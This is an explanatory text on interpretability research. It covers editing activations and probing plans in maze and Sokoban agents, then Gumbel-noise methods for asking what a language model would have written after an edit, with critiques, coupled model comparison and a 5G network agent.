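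The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. They looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels in which the high activations followed the cheese.

They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, activations from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the point where the routes separate in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

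A stricter test gave weaker support. It measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | From a maze with the cheese in the same place | From any maze |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first figure is 70 per cent of the second. It would be zero if the 11 channels carried only the cheese's position, so they evidently carry other information too. Mini and colleagues point out that the average may hide large changes at a few important squares.

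### Moving the goal with one number

Next, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often ran to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese. It did not always run there, but it did not always run to real cheese either. Some parts of the maze were much harder to send it to than others.

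Rather than count the mazes in which the agent arrived, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take each step of the direct path to the target. For a path of n steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all possible targets. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. On a path of ten steps, these scores would mean a 1.3 or 2.6 per cent chance of walking the whole path without a wrong move, although the agent could still arrive after a detour. Part of the score reflects where the agent would have gone anyway. Targets far from its usual path to the top right had lower scores, both with and without an edit.

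Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-tracking parts they had not found. The hand-made pattern may also have poorly imitated the activations real cheese produces.

To remove the cheese from the network's activations, they recorded the whole layer with the agent at the start, once with cheese in the maze (a₊) and once without (a₋). They then subtracted the difference wherever the agent went:

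a′ = a − (a₊ − a₋)

On the starting square, a equals a₊, so a′ equals a₋ and the network necessarily acts as if there were no cheese. The informative results come from other squares, where the agent's new position has changed the activations. In 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the square where the routes separate. It often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A difference recorded in one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position.

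Adding the difference instead of subtracting it did not attract the agent more strongly to cheese. This may be because the later layers already respond to cheese as strongly as they can, so doubling the signal makes no difference. By contrast, adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

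Unlike a goal, which can be a single place, a plan is a sequence of moves. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in model of the game to search through.

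Its network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers. Each layer has a memory with 32 activations for every square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. As a functional causal model, it repeats the same equations at every tick:

gₙ = F(gₙ₋₁, x)

where gₙ is the content of the memories after tick n and x is the current board. An edit to the memory at one tick can therefore affect moves many steps later.

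Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. One set predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. "Never" was also a possible answer. For each answer k, the probe multiplies the square's activations g by a list of weights wₖ and adds up the results:

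sₖ = wₖ · g

The probe predicts whichever answer has the highest score. The F1 scores account for both missed and false predictions and are averaged over the five answers. A perfect probe would have an F1 score of 1.

| What the probe received | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3 × 3 area of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Last layer's activations for one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
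| Last layer's activations for a 3 × 3 area | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some routes that would have made the puzzle impossible disappeared, and others changed when the researchers added a wall in the way.

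### Writing in a different plan

The weights of a probe can also serve as an edit. To write answer k onto a square, Bush and colleagues added wₖ to that square's activations:

g′ = g + wₖ

This is a redesign, because the memory still responds to the board and to its own earlier content.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent chose the short option. To edit its plan, they wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route and one arrow onto the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

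| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely between vectors. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes send the agent along the other one. The content of the edit still mattered, since the probe vectors did better in every layer.

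In the examples that Bush and colleagues decoded, the network completed the new plan itself. They wrote only the first arrow of the long route, but a few steps later the probes showed the rest of it, and the agent followed it. Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's own path than for the boxes. The agent's choice of path therefore seems to depend heavily on which squares its memory rules out. The strength of the edit also mattered, since weak edits did little and very strong ones probably pushed the activations outside their normal range.

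The researchers used another set of levels to test whether an edit could improve the agent's play. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. Without an edit, the agent failed all 200 levels, but it could solve many of them when the researchers wrote in an arrow for stepping into the corridor or for pushing the first box aside.

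The best layer for an edit depended on whether it targeted the agent or the box. In layer 2, the vector for the agent's step worked very well, while the vector for the box did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box vector worked much better than the agent vector. Someone who tried the box edit only in layer 2 might have concluded that plans for boxes did not affect the agent's moves.

### Extra time to think

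The agent could also solve most of the corridor levels without an edit if it had more time. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for up to five steps before its first move, which gave it up to 15 extra ticks. In 1,000 ordinary games, the moves decoded by the probes predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately as these ticks passed.

If the agent searches backwards from the end of the corridor, a longer corridor should take more time. The researchers tested 80 levels at each of four lengths and recorded how many extra steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

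| Length of corridor | Extra steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The agent began to benefit from extra time during the same period of training in which its plans became readable. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this is weaker evidence of a connection than the edits in the corridor levels, which produced the same improvement as extra time without adding any ticks.

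### The weights that extend a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plans of another Sokoban network of the same design without using probes. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and labelled 59 of them path channels. A high activation at a square in one of these channels usually means that a box or the agent will move from that square in the channel's direction. Some channels represent moves within about the next ten steps and others represent later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

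To test the labels, they erased only the value a channel carried over from the previous step, setting it to zero and letting the network recalculate the channel from the current board. This kept the activations closer to those of normal play. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. For 37 randomly chosen path channels, the drop was 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels edited did not fully explain the difference.

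They also edited activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it would have chosen, over 10,000 moves:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box movement, using probe vectors | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent movement, using probe vectors | 20.7% |

The first row is the least informative about planning because its channels feed the final choice of action, so editing them is close to choosing the action directly. The agent-movement channels did less well partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes scored lower because they put weight on channels that vary with the plan but do not affect the agent's actions.

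Because each channel is a map of the board, the researchers could also work out how the weights between channels build a plan:

1. Weights that respond to the picture activate a few squares beside the boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
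4. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

They checked several of these steps by changing the network. When they zeroed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good paths both stayed active. When they made the negative activations positive, paths that would have faded survived 85.1 per cent of the time in the channels for distant moves and 48.9 per cent of the time in those for near ones. In one level, the resulting plan went through a wall.

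The third change redesigned the weights that maintain and update the memory. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded before they were complete. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 let it solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 for the original network. A factor of 1.4 made the activations chaotic on a 40 × 40 level.

An edit also helped explain why the agent usually takes the shortest route. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two incomplete paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven. The network kept the longer path when each was missing two squares, but kept the shorter one when the longer was missing three and the shorter two. It therefore seems to favour the path that connects first, rather than comparing lengths. Ordinary games would rarely reveal the difference, because a short path usually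 connects first.

Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and connections. The account is still incomplete and does not explain, for example, how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

### What an edit adds to a probe

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose that the activation g₁ is 1 when the plan is to go right and 0 otherwise, and that g₂ is a copy of g₁ which no later layer reads. Three probes could all predict the plan perfectly:

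| Probe's weights on g₁ and g₂ | Accuracy | Change in g₁ when the weights are added as an edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | 100% | ½ |
| 0 and 1 | 100% | 0 |

Adding the third probe's weights would not change the agent's action, even though the action depends on the information that the probe reads. A failed edit may therefore mean that the network does not use the information, or that the edit changed the wrong copy of it.

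In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in language-model agents that moved around a small grid or shopped on a simulated website. They used probes to estimate which available action was best. On the grid, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model, and the reverse was true in less than 2 per cent. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had small, inconsistent effects on the agent's preferences.

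The researchers then measured how the activations changed when the action values actually changed, for instance when a grid square was blocked instead of free. Adding this natural change to the activations influenced the agent more reliably, especially in later layers. The activations therefore contained information that could be used to steer the agent, but the best direction for reading that information was not the best for editing it. The result also fits Luo and colleagues' view that these agents often fail to act on what they represent, though a probe trained on the right answers may compute part of the answer itself.

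The timing of an edit can also matter. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to decode a rough map and multi-step plans from a language model moving through a grid. The model's activations held more information about the layout and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next action afterwards. Editing the map after the reasoning might therefore have no effect, even if the map had shaped the decision earlier.

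Finding an edit that works is also harder than training a probe. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents the trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' question, but not their results. The team recovered 75.8 per cent of the findings on average. It did better on probing than on interventions, and it did not discover that the Sokoban agent searches in both directions.

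A successful edit shows what the edited part can do, but not what it normally does. The same is true of Mueller's remedy of adding activity to a redundant component. To learn how the network normally produces its behavior, researchers have to study its ordinary activations and what changes when those are removed.

For the maze agent, the activation swaps provide some of that evidence because the inserted values came from real mazes. They support the claim that the 11 channels are one route by which the cheese affects the agent, but the stronger effect of real cheese suggests that there are others. The evidence is stronger for the Sokoban networks. Their path channels predict moves in ordinary games, erasing the information stored in those channels leaves many levels unsolved, and the weights show how the plans come to be stored there. However, the removal results are averages over many levels.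 To find out whether a stored path caused a particular push, an analyst would have to remove that path in that game and see whether the agent still made the push.

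## What a language model would have written had it been edited

If an agent always takes its most probable action, an analyst can edit it, restart the same game and see what it would have done. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability. If someone edits a language model and runs it again on the same prompt, the new text differs from the old one both because the edit changed the probabilities and because the program drew new random numbers.

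Different random numbers can change a text a great deal, even if the model is not edited. Suppose a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.88 and "Rome" with probability 0.12. Two runs will give different words 21 per cent of the time. If a text contains 25 such choices, two runs will agree on all of them about three times in a thousand.

Sampling repeatedly from the edited model would show how often it writes "Rome", but not what it would have written in place of one particular sentence. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding that out, which keeps the random draws that produced the original sentence and changes only the model.

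### Scores plus noise

Before choosing a word, a language model calculates a score ℓ(w) for every word w in its vocabulary, which also includes fragments of words and a marker for the end of the text. The scores determine the probabilities:

p(w) = exp(ℓ(w)) / Σ exp(ℓ(v))

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This formula does not specify how the program draws a word. Ravfogel and colleagues write the draw as an equation:

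wₜ = the word w with the largest ℓ(w) + uₜ(w)

Here uₜ(w) is noise, drawn separately for every word w at every position t in the text from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). By a known theorem, each word is then chosen with exactly the probability p(w). The language model is now a functional causal model in which the noise is exogenous, and the noise and the prompt determine everything else. An edit replaces the equations that produce the scores and keeps the noise the same.

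Suppose that only two words are possible. The original model gives "Paris" a score of 2 and "Rome" a score of 0, and the edited model gives them 1 and 1.2. Here are two sets of noise that could have produced the original "Paris":

| Noise (Paris, Rome) | Original totals | Original word | Edited totals | Edited word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0 | Paris | 0.5, 2.2 | Rome |
| 1.5, 0.2 | 3.5, 0.2 | Paris | 2.5, 1.4 | Paris |

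The edit reverses the result in the first row, where "Paris" won narrowly, but not in the second, where its margin was too large.

### Recovering the noise from a sentence

Unless the program has saved its noise, the analyst has to infer it from the text. Ravfogel and colleagues do this one position at a time:

1. Run the original model on the preceding words to get the scores.
2. Draw a total for the word that actually appeared. The largest total follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(ℓ(v)), which is about 2.13 in the example.
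3. Draw a total for every other word from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that word's own score, allowing only values below the winner's total.
4. Subtract each word's score from its total. What remains is the noise.
5. After doing this for the whole sentence, generate a new one with the edited model, adding the recovered noise to its scores at each position. If the new sentence is longer than the old one, draw fresh noise for the extra words.

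A sentence does not determine its noise completely, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals. In the example, let d be the noise for "Rome" minus the noise for "Paris". The original model writes "Paris" if d is below 2, which has a probability of 0.881. The edited model also writes "Paris" if d is below −0.2, which has a probability of 0.450. Given that the original model wrote "Paris", the edited model would therefore have written "Rome" with a probability of

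(0.881 − 0.450) / 0.881 = 0.49

A fresh run of the edited model would write "Rome" with probability 0.55. The counterfactual probability is lower because observing "Paris" is evidence that the noise favoured that word.

An edit that changes none of the scores serves as a check on the procedure, because the recovered noise then reproduces the original sentence exactly. Any difference between the new sentence and the original, up to the original's length, must therefore come from the edit.

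### Side effects of common edits

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to test three ways of changing a model. Knowledge editing adjusts some of the weights to change a single fact. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, and instruction tuning retrains the model on example requests and suitable answers. A precise edit should leave unrelated text unchanged, so the researchers used the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences as prompts. The original model continued each prompt for up to 25 words or word fragments, and the researchers then worked out what the edited model would have written.

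They measured the difference by edit distance, the share of the text that would have to change to turn one version into the other. Knowledge editing was the most precise, with distances of 10 to 15 per cent, while steering and instruction tuning changed more. The randomly chosen examples that they published follow the same pattern:

| Edit | Model | Intended change | Examples that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
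| Knowledge editing | GPT2-XL | The Louvre is in Rome | 1 of 5 |
| Knowledge editing | GPT2-XL | Koalas live in New Zealand | 1 of 5 |
| Steering | GPT2-XL | Treat text about men like text about women | 5 of 5 |
| Steering | LLaMA3-8b | The same | 5 of 5 |
| Steering | LLaMA3-8b | More truthful answers | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction tuning | LLaMA3-8b | Follow instructions | 5 of 5 |

Some changes are easy to connect with the edit. The model with the new fact about koalas also moved a species of moth from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and northern Italy, so the edit may have affected statements about where animals live in general. Others have no obvious connection. In a separate set of biographies, steering for gender moved one professor from education to microbiology. In another biography, it changed "she" to "he", although it was meant to make the text more like text about women.

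These results show that the edits affected text they were not meant to affect, but the results are less reliable for ranking the methods. Ravfogel and colleagues could not get knowledge editing to work on LLaMA3-8b, so it can be compared directly only with the gender steering on GPT2-XL. Instruction tuning is also supposed to change how a model writes, so a large distance after instruction tuning is not necessarily a fault.

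Edit distance can also exaggerate a small effect. Once the edited model writes one different word, every later score depends on that word, and the texts diverge. The noise is also tied to word positions, so if the new sentence has one extra word near the start, the noise that helped select the original seventh word now applies one place too early. A single close choice between two words may therefore change almost the whole sentence.

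### The Louvre in Rome

In a second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues examined sentences that the edit was supposed to change. They used 13 prompts, such as "I visited the Louvre, which is located in", and kept 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6 per cent put the Louvre in Rome and 45.4 per cent still mentioned Paris.

The second figure does not mean that the edited model would write "Paris" in 45 per cent of fresh runs, because all 75 originals mentioned Paris and so their noise tended to favour it, as in the two-word example. Three of the 13 prompts also contained "Paris", and any sentences from them probably had to keep it. But a strong edit would have overcome most of the noise. If the edited scores in the example were 0 for "Paris" and 5 for "Rome", about 99 per cent of the original "Paris" answers would have become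 "Rome". This suggests that the edit was weak in at least some of these contexts.

The counterfactuals also changed more than the city. In one original sentence, someone called Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, but in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the edit may have side effects, or that the model may already have associated Rome with popes.

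The analyst could separate these explanations with a further counterfactual, running the original model with the same noise but forcing it to write "Rome" at that point and then letting it continue. If Pope Hadrian still appeared, the word "Rome" would be enough to explain his appearance. Otherwise, the edited weights must have contributed in some other way. This resembles the distinction between direct and total effects in the experiments that removed layers from language models.

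### Other noise, other answers

The Gumbel equation is only one way to produce the right probabilities. Another is inverse transform sampling, which lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the word on which a single random number falls.

Suppose a sentence can end in "Paris", "Rome" or "London", and an edit changes their probabilities from 50, 25 and 25 per cent to 25, 50 and 25 per cent. The original model wrote "London", whose probability the edit did not change. These are the probabilities of what the edited model would have written:

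| Method | Paris | Rome | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the order Paris, Rome, London | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Line in the order Rome, London, Paris | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gumbel noise | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Fresh run | 25% | 50% | 25% |

With the first order, "London" occupies the last quarter of the line both before and after the edit. With the second order, "London" occupies the second quarter before the edit and "Rome" occupies it afterwards. All four methods give the correct probabilities for the original and the edited model, so it is impossible to tell from ordinary runs which method is right. The same is true of the coin that decides whether an attack in a game succeeds.

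One argument for Gumbel noise is that it satisfies a condition called counterfactual stability. The outcome may change to another word only if the edit multiplies that word's probability by more than it multiplies the original word's. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two words, A and B. If a model with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B wrote A, and a change raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the counterfactual must still be A. The paper developed a similar method at about the same time. Inverse transform sampling can violate the condition, depending on the arbitrary order of the words. But both orders in the table satisfy it, so stability alone does not single out Gumbel noise. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other methods also satisfy it.

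They defend the choice of Gumbel noise mainly by its simplicity and by precedent. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that when a person chooses, each option has a fixed value plus independent random noise, and the person picks the option with the highest total. A theorem shows that if a language model works this way and has more than two words to choose from, only Gumbel noise gives the usual probabilities. But the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular model's sampler works this way.

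Sometimes we can settle the question by looking at the program itself. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements the Gumbel method. For a model that uses this sampler, the Gumbel equation describes what the program does.

### Is a fresh run the right answer after all?

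*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) questions the need for hidden noise. A computer generates random numbers by a fixed calculation, which may start from something like the time of day. If we included that calculation in the causal model, what the language model would have written for a different prompt could depend on when we suppose it ran. Beckers considers such details irrelevant to what people mean by a language model, and proposes treating the choice of each word as truly random.

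A nondeterministic causal model gives every variable a probability distribution that depends on its causes, with no noise behind it. If all of a variable's causes keep their actual values, the variable keeps its actual value too. If any cause is different, what actually happened tells us nothing about the variable, and we use its ordinary probabilities. Every word that a language model writes depends on the whole prompt, so any change to the prompt changes a cause of every word. Beckers proves that the counterfactual distribution is then

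P*(y* | y, x, x*) = P(y* | x*)

where x and y are the actual prompt and output, x* is the new prompt and y* is a possible new output. The original output y has dropped out of the right-hand side. To find out what the model would have written, one simply runs it on the new prompt, which works even for commercial models whose internals are secret.

The two views differ sharply when a change has no effect on the probabilities. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and editing the prompt doesn't change that. Under counterfactual stability, the model would certainly have picked the same number. On Beckers's view, the chance of that is one in a thousand, because even an added comma that doesn't affect the probabilities would lead to a new draw.

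This makes individual sentences uninformative about an edit's side effects, because a harmless edit would seem to rewrite nearly all of them. Beckers discusses only changed prompts and leaves edited weights to future work. The same reasoning would apply to edited weights if the weights count as a cause of every word. An analyst would then have to look for side effects by comparing the original and edited models' probabilities.

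Stability is less helpful for explanations of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed. Beckers points out that favouring outputs close to the original makes it harder to find a small change in the input that leads to a very different output.

Beckers also objects that Gumbel noise does more than enforce stability. In one example, the original outcome has become impossible, and the two that remain have ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Stability rules out neither outcome, yet Gumbel noise changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers instead proposes ruling out the outcomes that violate stability and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

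But this approach can give a word a different overall probability than the edited model does. In the example with three cities, an original "London" would become "Rome" 67 per cent of the time and otherwise stay the same. An original "Rome" would always stay "Rome", and an original "Paris" would become "Rome" half the time. Averaged over the original model's outputs, "Rome" would appear 67 per cent of the time, although the edited model writes it only 50 per cent of the time. Gumbel noise and fresh runs both avoid this inconsistency.

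### Words or meanings

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that inferring the noise for each word always makes the words already seen more likely in the counterfactual, whatever they mean in the new situation.

Their example is an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear. It can type 1 to face the bear, 2 to hide or 3 to run away, and it types 2. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where 2 means facing the lion and the other two options are cautious. The recovered noise makes the symbol "2" more likely, so under this method the agent is more likely to face the lion because it hid from the bear.

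Pona and colleagues add a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious, and infer the noise behind that variable instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise for the meaning from the situation and the meaning of the actual action.
2. Use this noise to predict the meaning of the action in the new situation.
3. Choose among the actions with that meaning in proportion to their ordinary probabilities.

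Suppose that a model meeting the lion would ordinarily choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 per cent, and that step 2 gives a 90 per cent chance of a cautious action. The cautious options, 1 and 3, keep their ratio of 2 to 3, so their probabilities become 36 and 54 per cent. Option 2, facing the lion, has the remaining 10 per cent.

The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs many samples. Someone also has to decide which meanings matter, either by supplying categories or by having another language model find them. Different categories could lead to different answers about the same action.

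Pona and colleagues repeated the gender steering of GPT2-XL on 250 biographies and checked how often the most likely profession changed. They did the same for emotions in Reddit comments after replacing the last word or fragment of the prompt:

| Test | Category | Noise for meanings | Noise for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered GPT2-XL | Profession | 4% | 40% |
| GPT2-XL with a changed prompt | Emotion | 2% | 32% |
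| Llama-3.2-1B with a changed prompt | Emotion | 5% | 37% |

The new method was bound to do well on this measure, because it favours the original category. Someone who wants to rewrite a biography without changing the person's job would prefer the first column of percentages, where there are fewer changes. But a method that favours the original profession might miss real side effects when the goal is to find out whether steering affects professions.

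Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, match the edited model's ordinary output. The same is true of Gumbel counterfactuals, so in principle both methods give the same frequency of each profession for a given prompt. They differ in which biographies change, and ordinary runs of the model cannot show which method is right.

### Changing the words instead of the model

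Chatzi and colleagues ask what would have followed if part of the text had been different. In one example, a language model has written a story about Captain Lyra, who loses her crew's love in pursuit of riches, and they ask how the story would have gone if the model had called her Captain Maeve. The weights stay the same, and the program reuses the noise it saved while writing the original. A fresh run could change the plot by chance, so reusing the noise makes it easier to see what depends on the name. Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias.

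McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, applied the idea to text written by students rather than by a model, to show the students improved versions of their own work. They inferred the noise that would have led a language model to write a student's text. They then asked the model for a version with a particular score, using the same noise multiplied by an adjustable number β. Raising β keeps the new version closer to the student's own.

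On summaries written by schoolchildren, the method's agreement with the requested scores was 0.668, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.327 for the best of three alternatives. Another alternative stayed closer to the original summaries, but its agreement was only 0.103. The generated texts may be useful for teaching, but they do not show what the student would have written. The noise describes how a language model could have produced the text, and changing β also changes the noise, which a true counterfactual would hold fixed.

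### Comparing models with the same noise

Replacing a whole model is an extreme edit. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give several models the same prompt and the same noise, so that chance doesn't favor any of them. They call this coupled generation.

Sharing noise between two models can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. Suppose model A answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time and model B 65 per cent. With separate noise, exactly one of them is right in 47 per cent of paired runs, and most of these disagreements are due to luck. With shared noise that satisfies counterfactual stability, B is right whenever A is, so they differ only in the 5 per cent of runs that reflect the real difference in accuracy. The variance of the difference falls from 0.4675 to 0.0475, so an equally precise estimate needs about a tenth as many runs.

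The savings were smaller in practice. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, comparing Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters took 40 per cent fewer samples. The saving reached 75 per cent for very similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. The models must also share a vocabulary, because each noise value is assigned to a particular word or word fragment.

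When people or other models judge which of two answers is better, shared noise can even change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, each with one good and one bad answer. The table shows how often each model gives the good answer and how often, on average, it beats another model:

| Model | Good answers, first prompt | Good answers, second prompt | Wins with separate noise | Wins with shared noise |
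|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

Model C ranks first and model A last with separate noise, but A ranks first with shared noise. A also gives the most good answers overall, 70 per cent compared with 69.5 for C and 69 for B, so shared noise gives the more sensible order in this example.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a smaller effect in real models. An AI judge compared answers to 500 questions from a public chatbot site. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed version of itself when the noise was separate, but the full model was ahead when the noise was shared. They did not check whether people would have agreed with the judge.

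### Agents that act on their surroundings

When a language model controls something, the outcome depends on chance outside the model as well as on the model's own noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that sets up a 5G mobile phone network. An operator describes what the network should do, the agent chooses the settings, the network returns measurements and the agent writes a report. The operator may then ask what the agent would have reported if the request had been different.

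The program can save the agent's Gumbel noise, but nobody records all the chance events in a network, such as when each phone sends data. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on a simulator to infer the simulator's noise from the agent's settings and the resulting measurements. To answer the operator's question, they replay the agent with the new request and its saved noise, run the simulator with the new settings and the inferred noise, and have the agent write a new report. The world models used the same idea to keep the obstacles fixed in Chrome's dinosaur game.

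They could check the answers because the "real" network was itself a detailed simulation, which they could rerun with the same random events. In 100 cases, an AI judge compared three reports with the true counterfactual one:

| Method | Closest to the true report | Average error in data speed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with saved and inferred noise | 92% | 0.15 |
| Fresh run on the "real" network | 8% | 0.28 |
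| Fresh run on the simulator | 0% | 0.33 |

The replay used a simplified simulator and still did better than a fresh run on the network itself, so keeping the random events of the original case mattered more than modeling the network perfectly. However, the simulator and the "real" network used the same software and layout, and a physical network would probably differ much more from its simulator.

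Because the inferred noise is uncertain, Farzaneh and colleagues also generate several possible reports. They use past cases with known true counterfactuals to decide which reports to keep and when to stop generating more, so that the set will probably contain at least one report close enough to the truth. These counterfactuals can come from a simulation, which can repeat its random events, but not from a physical network.
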